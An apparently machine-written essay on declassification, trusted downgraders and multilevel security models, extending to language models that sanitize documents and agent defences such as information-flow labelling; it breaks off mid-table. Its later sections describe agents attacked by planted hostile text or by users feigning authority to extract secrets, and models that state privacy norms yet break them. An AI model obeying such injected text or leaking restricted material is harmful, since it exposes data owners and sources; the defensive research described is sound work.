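# Declassification, trusted downgraders and language models used as sanitizers

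## Trusted subjects and downgrading in multilevel security

Multilevel security deals with computer systems that hold information at several levels of sensitivity and serve users who are not all allowed to read all of it. The field took shape in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force worried about sharing one mainframe among people with different clearances. Its main aim is to keep secrets from people without the clearance to read them. But organisations that keep secrets also have to release some information. For example, a headquarters that plans an operation in secret must eventually send orders to the units that will carry it out. Declassification is the deliberate release of restricted information to readers who previously had no right to it. In a computer system, the component that performs this release is usually called a trusted downgrader.

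The downgraders in the older literature are mostly encryption devices, programs that check records before releasing them, and people working with special editors. A large language model is a newer candidate. It can act as a sanitizer by reading a restricted document and writing a version without the sensitive parts. Whether that version should be released depends on the requirements for a downgrader, some of which the theory of multilevel security defines exactly.

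Suppose a firm will close one of its 16 sites, four of which are on the coast. To an outsider, all 16 are equally likely to close. A memo names the site and the employee who reported the closure. The firm's contractors are allowed to learn from the memo only whether deliveries will be disrupted next quarter.

### Labels and the two rules

Governments classify documents, in ascending order, as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Ross Anderson explains in *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that information was originally meant to be Secret if a leak could lead to deaths and Top Secret if it could lead to many deaths. Employees hold clearances on the same scale, according to how thoroughly the government has vetted them. Codewords, each of which might stand for one intelligence source or operation, restrict access further. A reader needs every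 codeword on a document as well as a high enough clearance. Documents with the same set of codewords form a compartment.

A label combines a level with a set of compartments. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. For example, Top Secret with the compartments Crypto and Daffodil dominates Secret with Crypto. Top Secret with only Daffodil and Secret with Crypto do not dominate each other, because each lacks the other's compartment. Labels therefore form a partial order, and when neither of two labels dominates the other, information may not pass between them in either direction. The firm's memo needs only two labels, High for the board and Low for the contractors.

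*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a series of reports that turned the rules for handling classified paper documents into a mathematical model. The model has subjects, which are users and the programs running for them, and objects, which are files and other containers. Under the "no reading up" rule, a subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's label. Under the "no writing down" rule, which Bell and LaPadula named the star-property, a subject may not write to an object whose label lies below the subject's current level.

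The ban on reading up works like a filing clerk who gives files only to people cleared to see them. The need for a ban on writing down is less obvious. A cleared official can always copy a secret onto a postcard, and governments rely on vetting and discipline to prevent it, but nobody vets programs that way. Suppose a contractor writes a useful spreadsheet add-on with a few hidden lines in it, and a board member installs it. The add-on runs with the board member's clearance, so it can open the memo, and it copies the name of the site into a file labelled Low. The contractor then opens the Low file, which he is allowed to do, and learns the secret without anyone having read up.

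Security people call such a program a Trojan horse. Bell and LaPadula gave this reason for their rule in a passage that Rushby (1986) quotes in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*. They expected systems to provide "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself", so a malicious program could leak a secret by putting it in a container with a lower label. Anderson recalls the scare when people found that the Pentagon's worldwide command and control system was vulnerable to Trojan horses. After that, only users with a Top Secret clearance could work on it.

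A reference monitor, a component of the operating system that checks each access, enforces the policy. The idea comes from a 1972 planning study for the Air Force by James Anderson, who wanted the monitor small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The monitor and everything else whose failure could break the policy make up the trusted computing base.

### Subjects outside the rule

Strictly enforcing the ban on writing down makes a system almost unusable. A process that has read a Secret Crypto file must label everything it writes afterwards at least Secret Crypto. If it then opens a Top Secret Daffodil file, it must label all its later output, including temporary files, Top Secret Crypto Daffodil. Anderson warns that without a good deal of care everything ends up in the highest compartment. In the firm, a session that has opened the memo could not even write a Low notice giving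 the canteen's opening hours.

Some information has to move from a higher level to a lower one. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) lists the distribution of battle plans, answers to freedom of information requests, and encrypted messages that must cross an insecure network. Anderson gives the example of an intelligence analyst who edits a Top Secret document down to Secret and needs a word processor that can save the result. A more routine case is a print server that has to store, label and print files from several levels.

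Bell and LaPadula dealt with all of this by exemption. McLean (1985), in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, gives the definition compactly. Let S be the set of all subjects and S′ a subset of it. The system enforces the star-property only on the members of S′, and the subjects outside S′ are the trusted subjects. In Rushby's notation, which uses T for the trusted set, the star-property requires that for every subject u *not* in T and every object n:

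- if u can alter n, then classification(n) ≥ current-level(u);
- if u can observe n, then current-level(u) ≥ classification(n).

Here ≥ means "dominates". Together, the two lines imply that an untrusted subject can write only to objects whose labels are at least as high as that of anything it can read at the same time. A subject in T is exempt from both lines, but it still cannot read above its clearance, because the ban on reading up applies to every subject.

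Under this definition of trust, a subject belongs to T simply because someone put it there, and the model places no condition on how it uses its exemption. A program that copies every Top Secret file to a public directory can belong to T just as a careful human reviewer can. In *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, written for vendors seeking one of the US government's evaluation classes, Williams (1992) insisted that exemptions are "not a license to violate policy". He also noted that if exempt subjects are left out of the model, a reader can no longer tell from it what policy the system really follows, which weakens any assurance drawn from analysing the model.

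A trusted subject can also leak information without being corrupted. Rushby retells a case in which a trusted subject copies material between two files with the same label, a harmless job. While it works, another subject raises the label of the source file and adds more sensitive material. The trusted subject then copies that material into the destination file, which still has the old label. Its designers had overlooked that labels could change while it was running.

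### System Z

McLean's more basic objection to the model bears directly on downgrading. Supporters of Bell and LaPadula cited the "Basic Security Theorem", which establishes that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every step keeps it within the rules. McLean proved the same theorem for a model that reverses the star-property, so that subjects may copy secrets into unclassified files. The theorem holds for almost any definition of "secure" because it is just induction over a sequence of states.

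McLean then built System Z to show how much the definition allows. He first presented it to an Arpanet discussion forum in June 1986 and later described it in *Reasoning About Security Models*. The system starts in a secure state and has only one kind of action. When any subject requests any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in its access table and grants the request.

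When a contractor asks to read the memo, System Z relabels the memo, the board and everyone else Low, then hands the memo over. The state satisfied both rules before the request, and it trivially satisfies them afterwards because all the labels are now equal. No one ever reads up or writes down, yet anyone can get any secret in the system by asking for it.

A natural objection is that System Z relies on changing labels, and that a sensible reading of the model forbids this (a restriction called tranquility). McLean answered that the published model contains no such ban, that one of Bell and LaPadula's own example rules changes the labels of objects, and that a model without label changes "would be too confining to be practical". Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, accused a recent critic of confusing a model in the engineer's sense, an abstraction for thinking about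 a problem, with a model in the foundational sense. That may be a fair defence of what he and LaPadula set out to do, but it does not help someone decide whether a particular system is safe.

Rushby's reading of the example rule supports McLean. The rule lets a subject change an object's label if four conditions hold, one of which stops untrusted subjects from lowering the label. Rushby notes that Bell and LaPadula's definition of security does not require that condition, though any real security plainly does.

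Later writers split tranquility into two forms. The strong form freezes all labels while the system runs, which rules out declassification by relabelling. The weak form allows a label to change as long as the change does not violate a defined security policy. Weak tranquility is the sensible choice, but it is close to circular for a downgrader because it assumes a policy on when labels may be lowered, which the downgrader lacks. McLean concluded that no definition built only from secure states can work, and that one must also restrict the steps between them. Declassification is such a step, and the states before and after it can both look secure whether or not the release was proper.

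### Noninterference

Another weakness of the Bell-LaPadula rules is that they govern containers, and information can travel without one. Rushby describes a channel, which he traces to P. S. Tasker of the Mitre Corporation, in which every step obeys the rules. A Trojan horse running at High reads the memo and then opens some of a set of Low files for reading. Four such files give 16 possible patterns of open and unopened files, one for each site. The program closes the memo, drops its own level to Low, and checks which Low files it has open to recover the name of the site. As a Low subject, it can now write that name to a Low file.

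In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does can change what the second group sees. This definition does not refer to containers. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) states it for a machine that starts in a state s₀ and responds to actions. Each action a belongs to a domain, dom(a), which might be a security level or a single component. A policy is a relation ⇝ between domains, where u ⇝ v means that u may interfere with v. Every domain may interfere with itself.

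Take any sequence of actions α. Write run(s₀, α) for the state the machine reaches after it, and purge(α, v) for what remains of α after deleting every action by a domain that may not interfere with v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every further action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

One can read the equation as comparing two runs of the machine. In the first, the board drafts the memo, revises it and files it, and then a contractor opens the notice page. The second is the same, but with all the board's actions deleted. The machine is insecure if the contractor's screen could differ between the two runs for even one history and one page he might open. Tasker's channel fails this test because the Trojan horse's choices at High change what a Low subject later finds.

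But noninterference is too strong for a firm that wants to warn its contractors. The one sentence they are supposed to get, a notice about disrupted deliveries, depends on the memo. It would disappear from the rerun, so noninterference forbids it.

### The Downgrader

Rushby's 1992 report contains a diagram of the policy people actually want. Information flows freely upwards through four levels, from Unclassified to Top Secret. A separate domain, the Downgrader, has arrows to and from it. Top Secret may interfere with the Downgrader, and the Downgrader may interfere with Confidential, but Top Secret may not interfere with Confidential directly.

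A relation is transitive if a ⇝ c holds whenever a ⇝ b and b ⇝ c both hold. The Downgrader's arrows are deliberately not transitive, because an arrow from Top Secret to Confidential would let information flow directly and make the Downgrader unnecessary.

No ordinary label can bring the Downgrader under the ordinary rules. Its label would have to dominate Top Secret, since it receives Top Secret information, and Confidential would have to dominate its label, since Confidential receives information from it. Confidential would then dominate Top Secret, which contradicts the ordering of the levels. Rushby proves more generally that labels can express exactly the transitive policies, so a downgrader must be an exception to the label system.

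The purge definition also fails here because it deletes every Top Secret action from Confidential's history, including those whose effects came through the Downgrader. In 1987, J. Thomas Haigh and William Young fixed this by deleting fewer actions. Their version, in Rushby's formulation, starts with a set of domains containing only the observer and works backwards from the end of the sequence. If an action's domain may interfere with any domain already in the set, it keeps the action and adds the action's domain to the set. Otherwise, it deletes the action. This function, called ipurge for "intransitive purge", replaces purge in the equation above.

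In the firm, let h be the board's filing of the memo and d an action by the Downgrader. To find what the contractor may see after h then d, we work backwards. We keep d, add the Downgrader to the set, and so keep h too. The contractor may therefore see effects of the memo. For d then h, no downgrading follows the board's action, so we remove h. A memo filed after the Downgrader's last action must not affect what the contractor sees.

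The ipurge definition still permits flows that look wrong. Van der Meyden (2007) reviews several criticisms in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, including his own. Eggert and colleagues illustrate his criticism with two High domains that each have a separate downgrader to Low. Each downgrader may receive information only about its own High domain. A system can satisfy the ipurge definition and still reveal to Low which High domain acted first. Neither downgrader is allowed that information, and combining everything the two are allowed to receive would not reveal it. Low therefore has information that should have passed through a downgrader, although neither downgrader ever held it.

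Van der Meyden's repair is to compute the most that each domain could have learned through permitted transmissions, and to require that its observations reveal no more than that. A stricter variant lets a domain pass on only what it has itself observed. If a reviewer releases a file containing hidden text that she never saw, the looser version can accept the release because she was entitled to see the text, but the stricter one rejects it. Eggert and colleagues prove that a computer can check a finite-state system against the ipurge definition, or against van der Meyden's looser one, in polynomial time. They also prove that no general algorithm exists for checking the stricter variant.

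All of these definitions specify which route information takes, but none limits what the Downgrader sends along it. Once the Downgrader has read the memo and acted, the contractor's screen may depend on anything in the memo. A Downgrader that posts the whole text satisfies the definitions as well as one that posts a single yes or no. Rushby acknowledged this in a footnote to another example, a device that encrypts message bodies but leaves the headers unencrypted: "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do." Eggert and colleagues likewise treat such policies as descriptions of a system's architecture and leave the trusted components to enforce any further constraints.

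That division of labour is reasonable for the encryption device. Its trusted parts have short instructions (encrypt everything; pass only headers of an approved form), and Eggert and colleagues describe them as simple enough to verify. Guards between classified networks do similar checking, and programming researchers use a property called delimited release to state exactly which facts a program may reveal. The firm's rule is also short, but applying it requires understanding sentences. "Deliveries will be disrupted next quarter" obeys the rule. If the Downgrader instead writes "Deliveries to the coast will be disrupted next quarter", the message follows the same approved route but cuts the contractor's list of possible closures from 16 sites to four.

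## How people decide what may be released

Human reviewers have long done the Downgrader's job in government offices, and their rules specify more fully than the security models what may be released. In the United States the main text is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed and the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the office announced new appeal procedures under it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2026).

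### Who has the authority

Under the order, an official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Expected damage makes the information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and exceptionally grave damage makes it Top Secret. An official who significantly doubts whether to classify information must leave it unclassified. The power to classify belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials who hold it by written delegation.

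Most classification decisions are "derivative", meaning that someone copies, extracts or summarises material that is already classified and carries its markings over to the new document. This takes training but no special authority. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. A language model that summarised a Secret report would be doing derivative work, but a person would presumably still have to answer for the markings, since the order requires whoever applies them to be identifiable.

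Lowering a classification label takes more authority than copying it onto a new document. The order gives that power to the official who first classified the information, that official's successor, a supervisor of either who has classification authority, and anyone the agency head has authorised in writing. The Director of National Intelligence may also declassify material about intelligence sources and methods after consulting the agency it came from. In some procedures, the President or Congress makes the final decision (Congressional Research Service, 2025). So an analyst may be allowed to summarise a Secret report but not to release the summary as Unclassified.

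### Guides and portion marks

Agencies use classification guides to pass original decisions on to the many people who make derivative ones. The guides list items of information and give the classification level of each. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that follows government secrecy, put the number of guides in use at more than two thousand when Obama signed the order.

Federal regulations, collected in eCFR's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), set the minimum contents of a classification guide. The guide must state precisely which elements of information need protection, and give each one a classification level, a reason for classifying it, and a date or event for declassification. It must also identify the responsible official and a contact for questions. Agencies must review their guides at least every five years.

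The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is stricter. Authors may not give a range such as "Unclassified to Secret". If an element's level depends on what accompanies it, they must list each case separately. For every classified entry, they must also briefly explain why the information is valuable, what damage its release would do, and how, if at all, someone could discuss the subject at the unclassified level. According to the manual, this detail is needed because users of a vague guide will interpret it themselves and so classify too much or too little. Authors are also asked to provide guides as spreadsheets so that software can read them.

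Some entries still need a good deal of interpretation. One of the manual's sample entries covers information whose compromise would "significantly and demonstrably change an adversary's behavior" in harmful ways. To apply it, an analyst has to predict how the adversary would react.

Authors then mark their documents portion by portion. A portion is usually a paragraph, but titles, tables and captions count too. Each begins with (TS), (S), (C) or (U), and the document takes the highest level found in any portion. A later reader can see from the marks which portions caused the classification.

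A reviewer cannot simply release every paragraph marked (U), because unclassified items can reveal something classified when they appear together. Classifying such a combination is called classification by compilation, and the order allows it only if the combination reveals an association that the separate items do not. If existing guidance does not cover a combination, the question goes back to an official with original classification authority.

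### Applying the exemptions

Much declassification happens by date. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency head may exempt specific information whose release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected" to cause one of nine results, such as identifying a human source, helping someone build weapons of mass destruction or weakening American codes. At 50 years, only two standing exemptions remain, one for human sources and one for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

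A reviewer reads an old record passage by passage, looking for information that fits an exemption. Passages that originated with another agency go to that agency for a decision. People outside government can also request a review of a particular document before its scheduled declassification date.

A record often lacks the facts needed to decide whether it can be released. One exemption protects intelligence methods "currently in use, available for use, or under development". A cable from the 1980s cannot show whether an agency still uses the method it describes. In a 2006 plan quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Foresees Reduced Declassification, New Loopholes*, the CIA said that many of its methods over 25 years old were still active and that it might revive some dormant ones. A model given only the cable could not apply this exemption reliably.

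Release depends less on a document's marking in Britain, where officials decide requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 by its content, whatever the marking. Information from the intelligence agencies is exempt outright, but for other national security material officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy. Under the American order, officials weigh these interests only in exceptional cases, which go to the agency head or a senior official.

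### A guide for the memo

The firm's memo is short enough to classify by hand. Suppose it reads:

> The Harwick site will close on 30 April. Ruth Haddon, who runs the loading bay there, reported the closure. Chilled deliveries to the coast will run three days late in May.

The next quarter runs from April to June. Four of the firm's 16 sites are on the coast and four handle chilled goods, but only Harwick does both. A guide in the official style might look like this:

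| Element of information | Label | Reason | Declassify on | What to say at Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether deliveries will be disrupted next quarter | Low | Contractors need to plan | Not applicable | State it in one sentence |
| Which site will close, and any detail that rules out a site | High | Staff do not know yet | Public announcement | Nothing |
| Who reported the closure, and that person's job or workplace | High | Colleagues might retaliate | Ten years after the memo | Nothing |
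| Anything else in the memo | High | Contractors have no need of it | Public announcement | Nothing |

If the author marks each sentence as a portion, the first two are plainly High. The last is also High, because "chilled" and "coast" each rule out 12 sites, but it is the only sentence that contains anything useful to the contractors. A clerk who released only the Low portions would therefore release nothing.

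### Redactions, tearlines and summaries

One option is to redact, which covers the restricted words and leaves the rest as the author wrote them. The memo would then read "deliveries will run late", with gaps around and between the words. The gap before "deliveries" would suggest that only some kinds of delivery are affected, and a contractor could guess which kinds from the length of the gap.

Intelligence agencies often write a tearline, a less restricted version of a report that sits below a line in the same document. *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Intelligence Community Directive 209), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2012, describes a tearline as giving the substance of a report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details. The tearline's facts and judgments must be consistent with the original. Someone who needs a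 tearline can propose wording, but the agency that produced the report must approve it. Agencies generally answer routine requests within seven days and urgent ones within 24 hours, and they must justify a refusal.

The memo's tearline is:

> Deliveries will be disrupted next quarter.

The guide alone was not enough to produce this sentence. The reviewer first had to decide that a three-day delay counts as disruption, a word the guide doesn't define. She also had to know which sites handle chilled goods, since nothing in the memo shows that "chilled" narrows the list. With the word removed, a contractor who carries only dry goods may hire drivers he does not need, and the reviewer must judge whether so broad a sentence is still consistent with the memo. Contractors will also learn what the sentence was written to hide if only those who serve the coast get the notice and they find out who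 else got it.

Leaving out sources makes a text safer but also harder to believe. For raw reports of threats inside the United States, the directive requires the agency to rate the source's credibility in the tearline as "undetermined" or "potentially credible", with as much context as it can safely give. The White House had the same problem in February 2022, when officials told reporters that Russia was preparing a staged attack as a pretext for invading Ukraine. In *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets*, Calabresi (2024) recounts that when an Associated Press reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman could only repeat the allegation.

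The officials running that programme learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics rather than whole reports. Their request form recorded the proposed wording, where the intelligence came from, who would use it and why it should be released. They also combined released facts with commercial satellite pictures and news reports. In September 2023 this process took two days to clear details of a Serbian troop build-up near Kosovo, whereas such requests had usually taken weeks.

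Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, printed in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), if a judge rules that a defendant in a criminal case may disclose particular classified information, the government can offer to replace it with a summary or with a statement admitting the facts that the information would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

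This test depends on what the reader can do with the text, whereas a classification guide covers only what the text reveals. Suppose a contractor is on trial for billing the firm for chilled deliveries that never reached Harwick in May, and his defence is that the closure stopped them. The tearline follows the guide but is almost useless to him. A judge would want a substitute that admitted the closure and its date, but the guide forbids disclosing either.

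Even an accurate summary may be inadequate. In *U.S. v. Libby*, which vLex reprints, a federal court opened hearings in November 2006 on whether the government's proposed substitutes met the test. Lewis Libby, formerly the Vice President's chief of staff, was charged with lying to investigators about conversations with reporters. He argued that urgent security matters had made him forget those conversations. A summary could describe those matters accurately and still hurt his defence by making them sound routine.

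### Disagreement between reviewers

Reviewers are bound to disagree when so much is left to their judgment. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that it is not unusual for the State Department to approve a document for declassification and the CIA to overrule it. The institute blames a lack of objective standards, both between agencies and within them, but does not say how often reviewers disagree. Official statistics would not show this either. The agencies' data on classification decisions were so poor that the Information Security Oversight Office stopped publishing government-wide counts after 2017.

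When an agency releases two versions of a document that were redacted differently, the two together can reveal more than either does alone. If one reviewer of the memo leaves in "to the coast" and another leaves in "chilled", each version alone narrows the closure to four possible sites, but a contractor who has both can tell that it is Harwick. Neither a reviewer nor a model can prevent this without knowing what earlier reviewers released.

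An appeals panel of experts and senior officials settles some disputes, and agencies must write its rulings into their guides. This should make later decisions more consistent, but the panel is slow. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of which arose because an agency missed a deadline.

Careful review is also expensive. The CIA reviewed nearly 97 million pages of 25-year-old documents between 1995 and 2006 and released 30 million. In its 2006 plan, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, the agency blamed "resource constraints" for its move from redacting passages towards passing or failing whole documents, and acknowledged that this would significantly reduce the number of documents it could release. Under such a system, the firm's memo would fail and the contractors would learn nothing about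 their deliveries. The expense of careful review is the main argument for having models propose redactions for people to approve.

### The costs of both mistakes

A wrongful release can expose a source or ruin a method of collection, and it is very hard to undo. The order lets an agency reclassify properly released information only if, among other conditions, the agency can recover it without drawing undue attention to it, which is seldom realistic once a file is online. In July 2026 President Trump said that Pulte, his acting intelligence director, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, quotes a former official who feared the loss of cyber exploits, damage to foreign relationships and deaths.

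The harm from overclassification is less visible. Local police may miss a warning, and legislators cannot judge a programme they are not allowed to read about. Overclassification can also weaken secrecy. Calabresi quotes Justice Potter Stewart's remark in the Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because people stop taking the labels seriously.

The order tells officials in significant doubt to leave information unclassified, but their incentives probably favor classifying it. A bad release can be traced to whoever approved it, while few people find out that a redaction was needless, since they cannot see what it covers. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to fine the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and to pay awards to staff who successfully challenge a classification.

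## Filtering what the model reads, or telling it what to withhold

Suppose the firm keeps the memo in a document store and gives staff and contractors a language-model assistant that uses the store to answer questions. A contractor asks whether deliveries will run normally next quarter. The firm must first decide whether the model may read the memo to answer him.

Under access control before generation, software removes whatever the contractor may not see from the model's input, so the model cannot repeat it. Under instructed withholding, the model reads the memo and is instructed to tell contractors only whether deliveries will be disrupted. Filtering protects the secret however the model behaves, but it also prevents the model from telling the contractor whether deliveries will be disrupted, which he should know. A model that has read the memo can tell him this, but it may also disclose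 the information about Harwick.

### Checking the reader's permissions

The simplest filter works on whole documents, each of which has a list of permitted readers. The assistant first establishes who is asking. A search program then finds documents relevant to the question, discards any whose list omits that person, and puts the rest into the model's prompt with the question. The user can't extract a discarded document by rephrasing the question, because the model never received it. This holds only if the model wasn't trained on the document and keeps no memory of other people's sessions.

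Many organisations already have the labels this requires. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point to mail servers that mark outside email as external, and to the sensitivity labels in Google Workspace and Microsoft SharePoint. They suggest giving any unlabelled document the most restrictive label.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate because it only allows or denies requests for access. A gate is enough if the person whose permissions it checks is the only one who will see the model's answer. But many assistants are now agents, meaning the model can call tools, for example to search a mailbox or send a message. A board member's agent may read the memo with permission and then write to a contractor, whose permissions nobody has checked.

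### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control deals with this by labelling every piece of data and working out a label for whatever the agent makes from it. The usual rule gives an output the lowest label that dominates the labels of all its inputs. If each label is a list of permitted readers, then for a text z made from x and y,

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

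Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this rule into Fides, a Microsoft system that labels every message and tool result an agent handles. Before each tool call, ordinary code, not a model, compares the labels with a policy. One policy permits an email only if every recipient may read everything that went into it. If the board member's agent reads the memo and drafts an email to a contractor, the draft inherits the memo's High label and the code blocks it, regardless of its content. Fides also keeps integrity labels, which spread in the same way and record whether an outsider could have written the data.

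Fides can store a tool result in a variable so that the result doesn't restrict everything the agent does afterwards. The planning model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. A quarantined model, which has no tools, can process the contents and put its output in a new variable with the combined label. The planning model can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

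CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates the work more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted data. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a Fides agent can look at a result and change course. CaMeL's plans are written in a subset of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a purpose-built language instead, because features such as exceptions make it hard to guarantee where information goes.

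In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) check the agent's programs before they run. The agent acts by writing short programs in the language Scala, which receive restricted files inside a wrapper type called Classified. A program can transform the contents only with a pure function, which cannot write a file, contact the network or have any other outside effect, and the result stays wrapped. If a program tries to send the text anywhere else, the compiler rejects it. When a program prints a wrapped value, the user's screen shows the text, but the agent gets only a row of asterisks. The agent can still pass the memo to a separate trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary. Wrapped text never enters the untrusted model's conversation, whereas CaMeL, Odersky and colleagues argue, loses track of its labels once a value enters the conversation as ordinary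 text.

Fides guarantees less than noninterference. It controls which data the agent copies out, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. Suppose an agent reads in the memo that a site is closing and, only for that reason, forwards an old Low notice about hiring spare drivers. The recipient can learn something from the notice's arrival, even though the notice contains nothing restricted. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because full noninterference would in practice forbid almost any Low-visible action once the agent had read something High. *SPA* (2026), a later design, narrows the gap by giving every step inside a conditional branch the label of the condition.

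SPA also checks text before displaying it to the user. By default, Fides checks only tool calls and treats the reply to the user as harmless, which makes sense when the user owns the data. In the contractor's case, the reply itself releases the data, so the firm would also need to check replies before they are displayed.

### The cost of one restricted sentence

The firm's classification guide allows contractors to read "Deliveries will be disrupted next quarter". But a model can only write that after reading the memo, so label propagation marks the sentence High and the filter withholds it. Likewise, if a forty-page report contains one restricted sentence, a summary of the whole report is restricted even if it doesn't mention that sentence. Security researchers call this problem label creep, and the older multilevel systems had it too.

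Labelling smaller pieces helps with the forty-page report, since the system can drop the restricted sentence and let the model read the rest, but it doesn't help with the memo, whose only useful sentence is High. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how finely to label a model's input as an open problem, because a model processes its whole input as one stream and may combine material from anywhere in it.

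Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure how enforcing policies affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated workplace applications. Enforcement cut the completion rate of a basic agent without variables from 75% to 37% on office tasks and from 93% to 20% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Fides, which uses variables, completed 59% of the office tasks and 48% of the Slack tasks under enforcement. Variables in this test hid untrusted data rather than secret data, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much protecting secrets would reduce completion. Some of the loss also occurred because GPT-4o used variables poorly. Switching to OpenAI's o1 model raised Fides's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better still.

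A better arrangement of agents recovers only part of the loss. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of random tasks without using a language model. Each task was a set of linked tool calls shared among several agents, and an agent that touched sensitive data stayed sensitive. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in a sensitive state. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents lowered that share, as did letting agents communicate directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central agent than when agents had direct links.

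Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need declassification as well as good design. Their simulation almost guarantees that result, since labels in it can never be lowered. Still, the best and worst layouts differed little, which suggests that a firm can't solve the problem by changing the layout.

Current agents mostly rely on a person to lower labels, which makes that person the trusted downgrader. Kolluri and colleagues extended Fides so that a user could vouch for untrusted data, but they deliberately added no equivalent for secret data. They thought the right answer depends too much on the situation, and preferred to ask the user about each blocked action. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a person can approve sending one exact text to one recipient. The approval works once and leaves the labels on the source unchanged.

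### Dropping labels the answer did not need

Some restricted inputs have no effect on the answer, and a system that could identify them could safely ignore their labels. To identify them, Siddiqui and colleagues first have the model answer from all the documents. Their system then takes each lower label in turn and measures how likely the model would be to write the same answer from only the documents at or below that label. If the answer remains nearly as likely, the model writes a new one from those documents alone, and the system returns that answer with the lower label.

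A wrong guess about which documents mattered can make the new answer worse, but it cannot add restricted text, because the model writing the answer no longer has the restricted documents. The decision itself can still leak a little information. If a contractor asks whether Harwick is taking bookings for June and is refused when he usually gets an answer, he can infer that some restricted document bears on the question.

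In a test on invented personal records, each question came with 14 documents, which gave about 16,000 possible subsets. Using models from the Llama 2 family, the method found exactly the right subsets for 86% of questions. When asked which documents they had used, the smaller model answered correctly for only 2% of questions and the larger for only 13%. The method did worse on news articles. Where a better label was possible, it found it in 57% of cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger, even when the search step supplied every relevant article.

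*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) avoids the extra answers. The tool examines a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text as it chooses each word. A classifier trained on labelled examples then predicts which inputs the output used. The check takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. For a closed model, whose internals are hidden, the tool can examine an open model's attention instead, with about the same accuracy.

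Xu and colleagues tested Sightline with four small open models on prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects. They tuned it to miss about 1% of the inputs that an output used. At that setting, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a separate test on an agent under attack, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the necessary ones.

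These gains are smaller than they look. Only 12–14% of the inputs in the main test had no effect on the output, so removing about half of their labels changes roughly five to nine inputs in every hundred. Sightline also keeps the original answer, so missing an input that affected it can release restricted information under a Low label. The 1% is an average over calls similar to those used for tuning. A contractor trying to find out about the closure would choose questions unlike those calls, and could ask hundreds.

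Neither method would release the notice about deliveries. It depends on the memo, so a perfect analysis would correctly keep it High.

### Asking the model to withhold

Early tests of discretion mostly measured whether models could state the rules. ConfAIde, a 2023 benchmark, tested them with questions about when sharing a secret would be appropriate. PrivacyLens later gave models tools and tasks, and found that a model could describe a privacy norm correctly and then break it while writing an email.

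In a more recent comparison, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a directory of secrets, including classified documents and API keys (passwords that programs use). In 120 trials, the agent had an ordinary task, but the material contained planted hostile text. In 11 more, the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to have authority. They ran each trial twice, once with the Classified wrapper and once with only the model to protect the secrets.

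| Model | Wrapper | No wrapper, planted text | No wrapper, malicious user |
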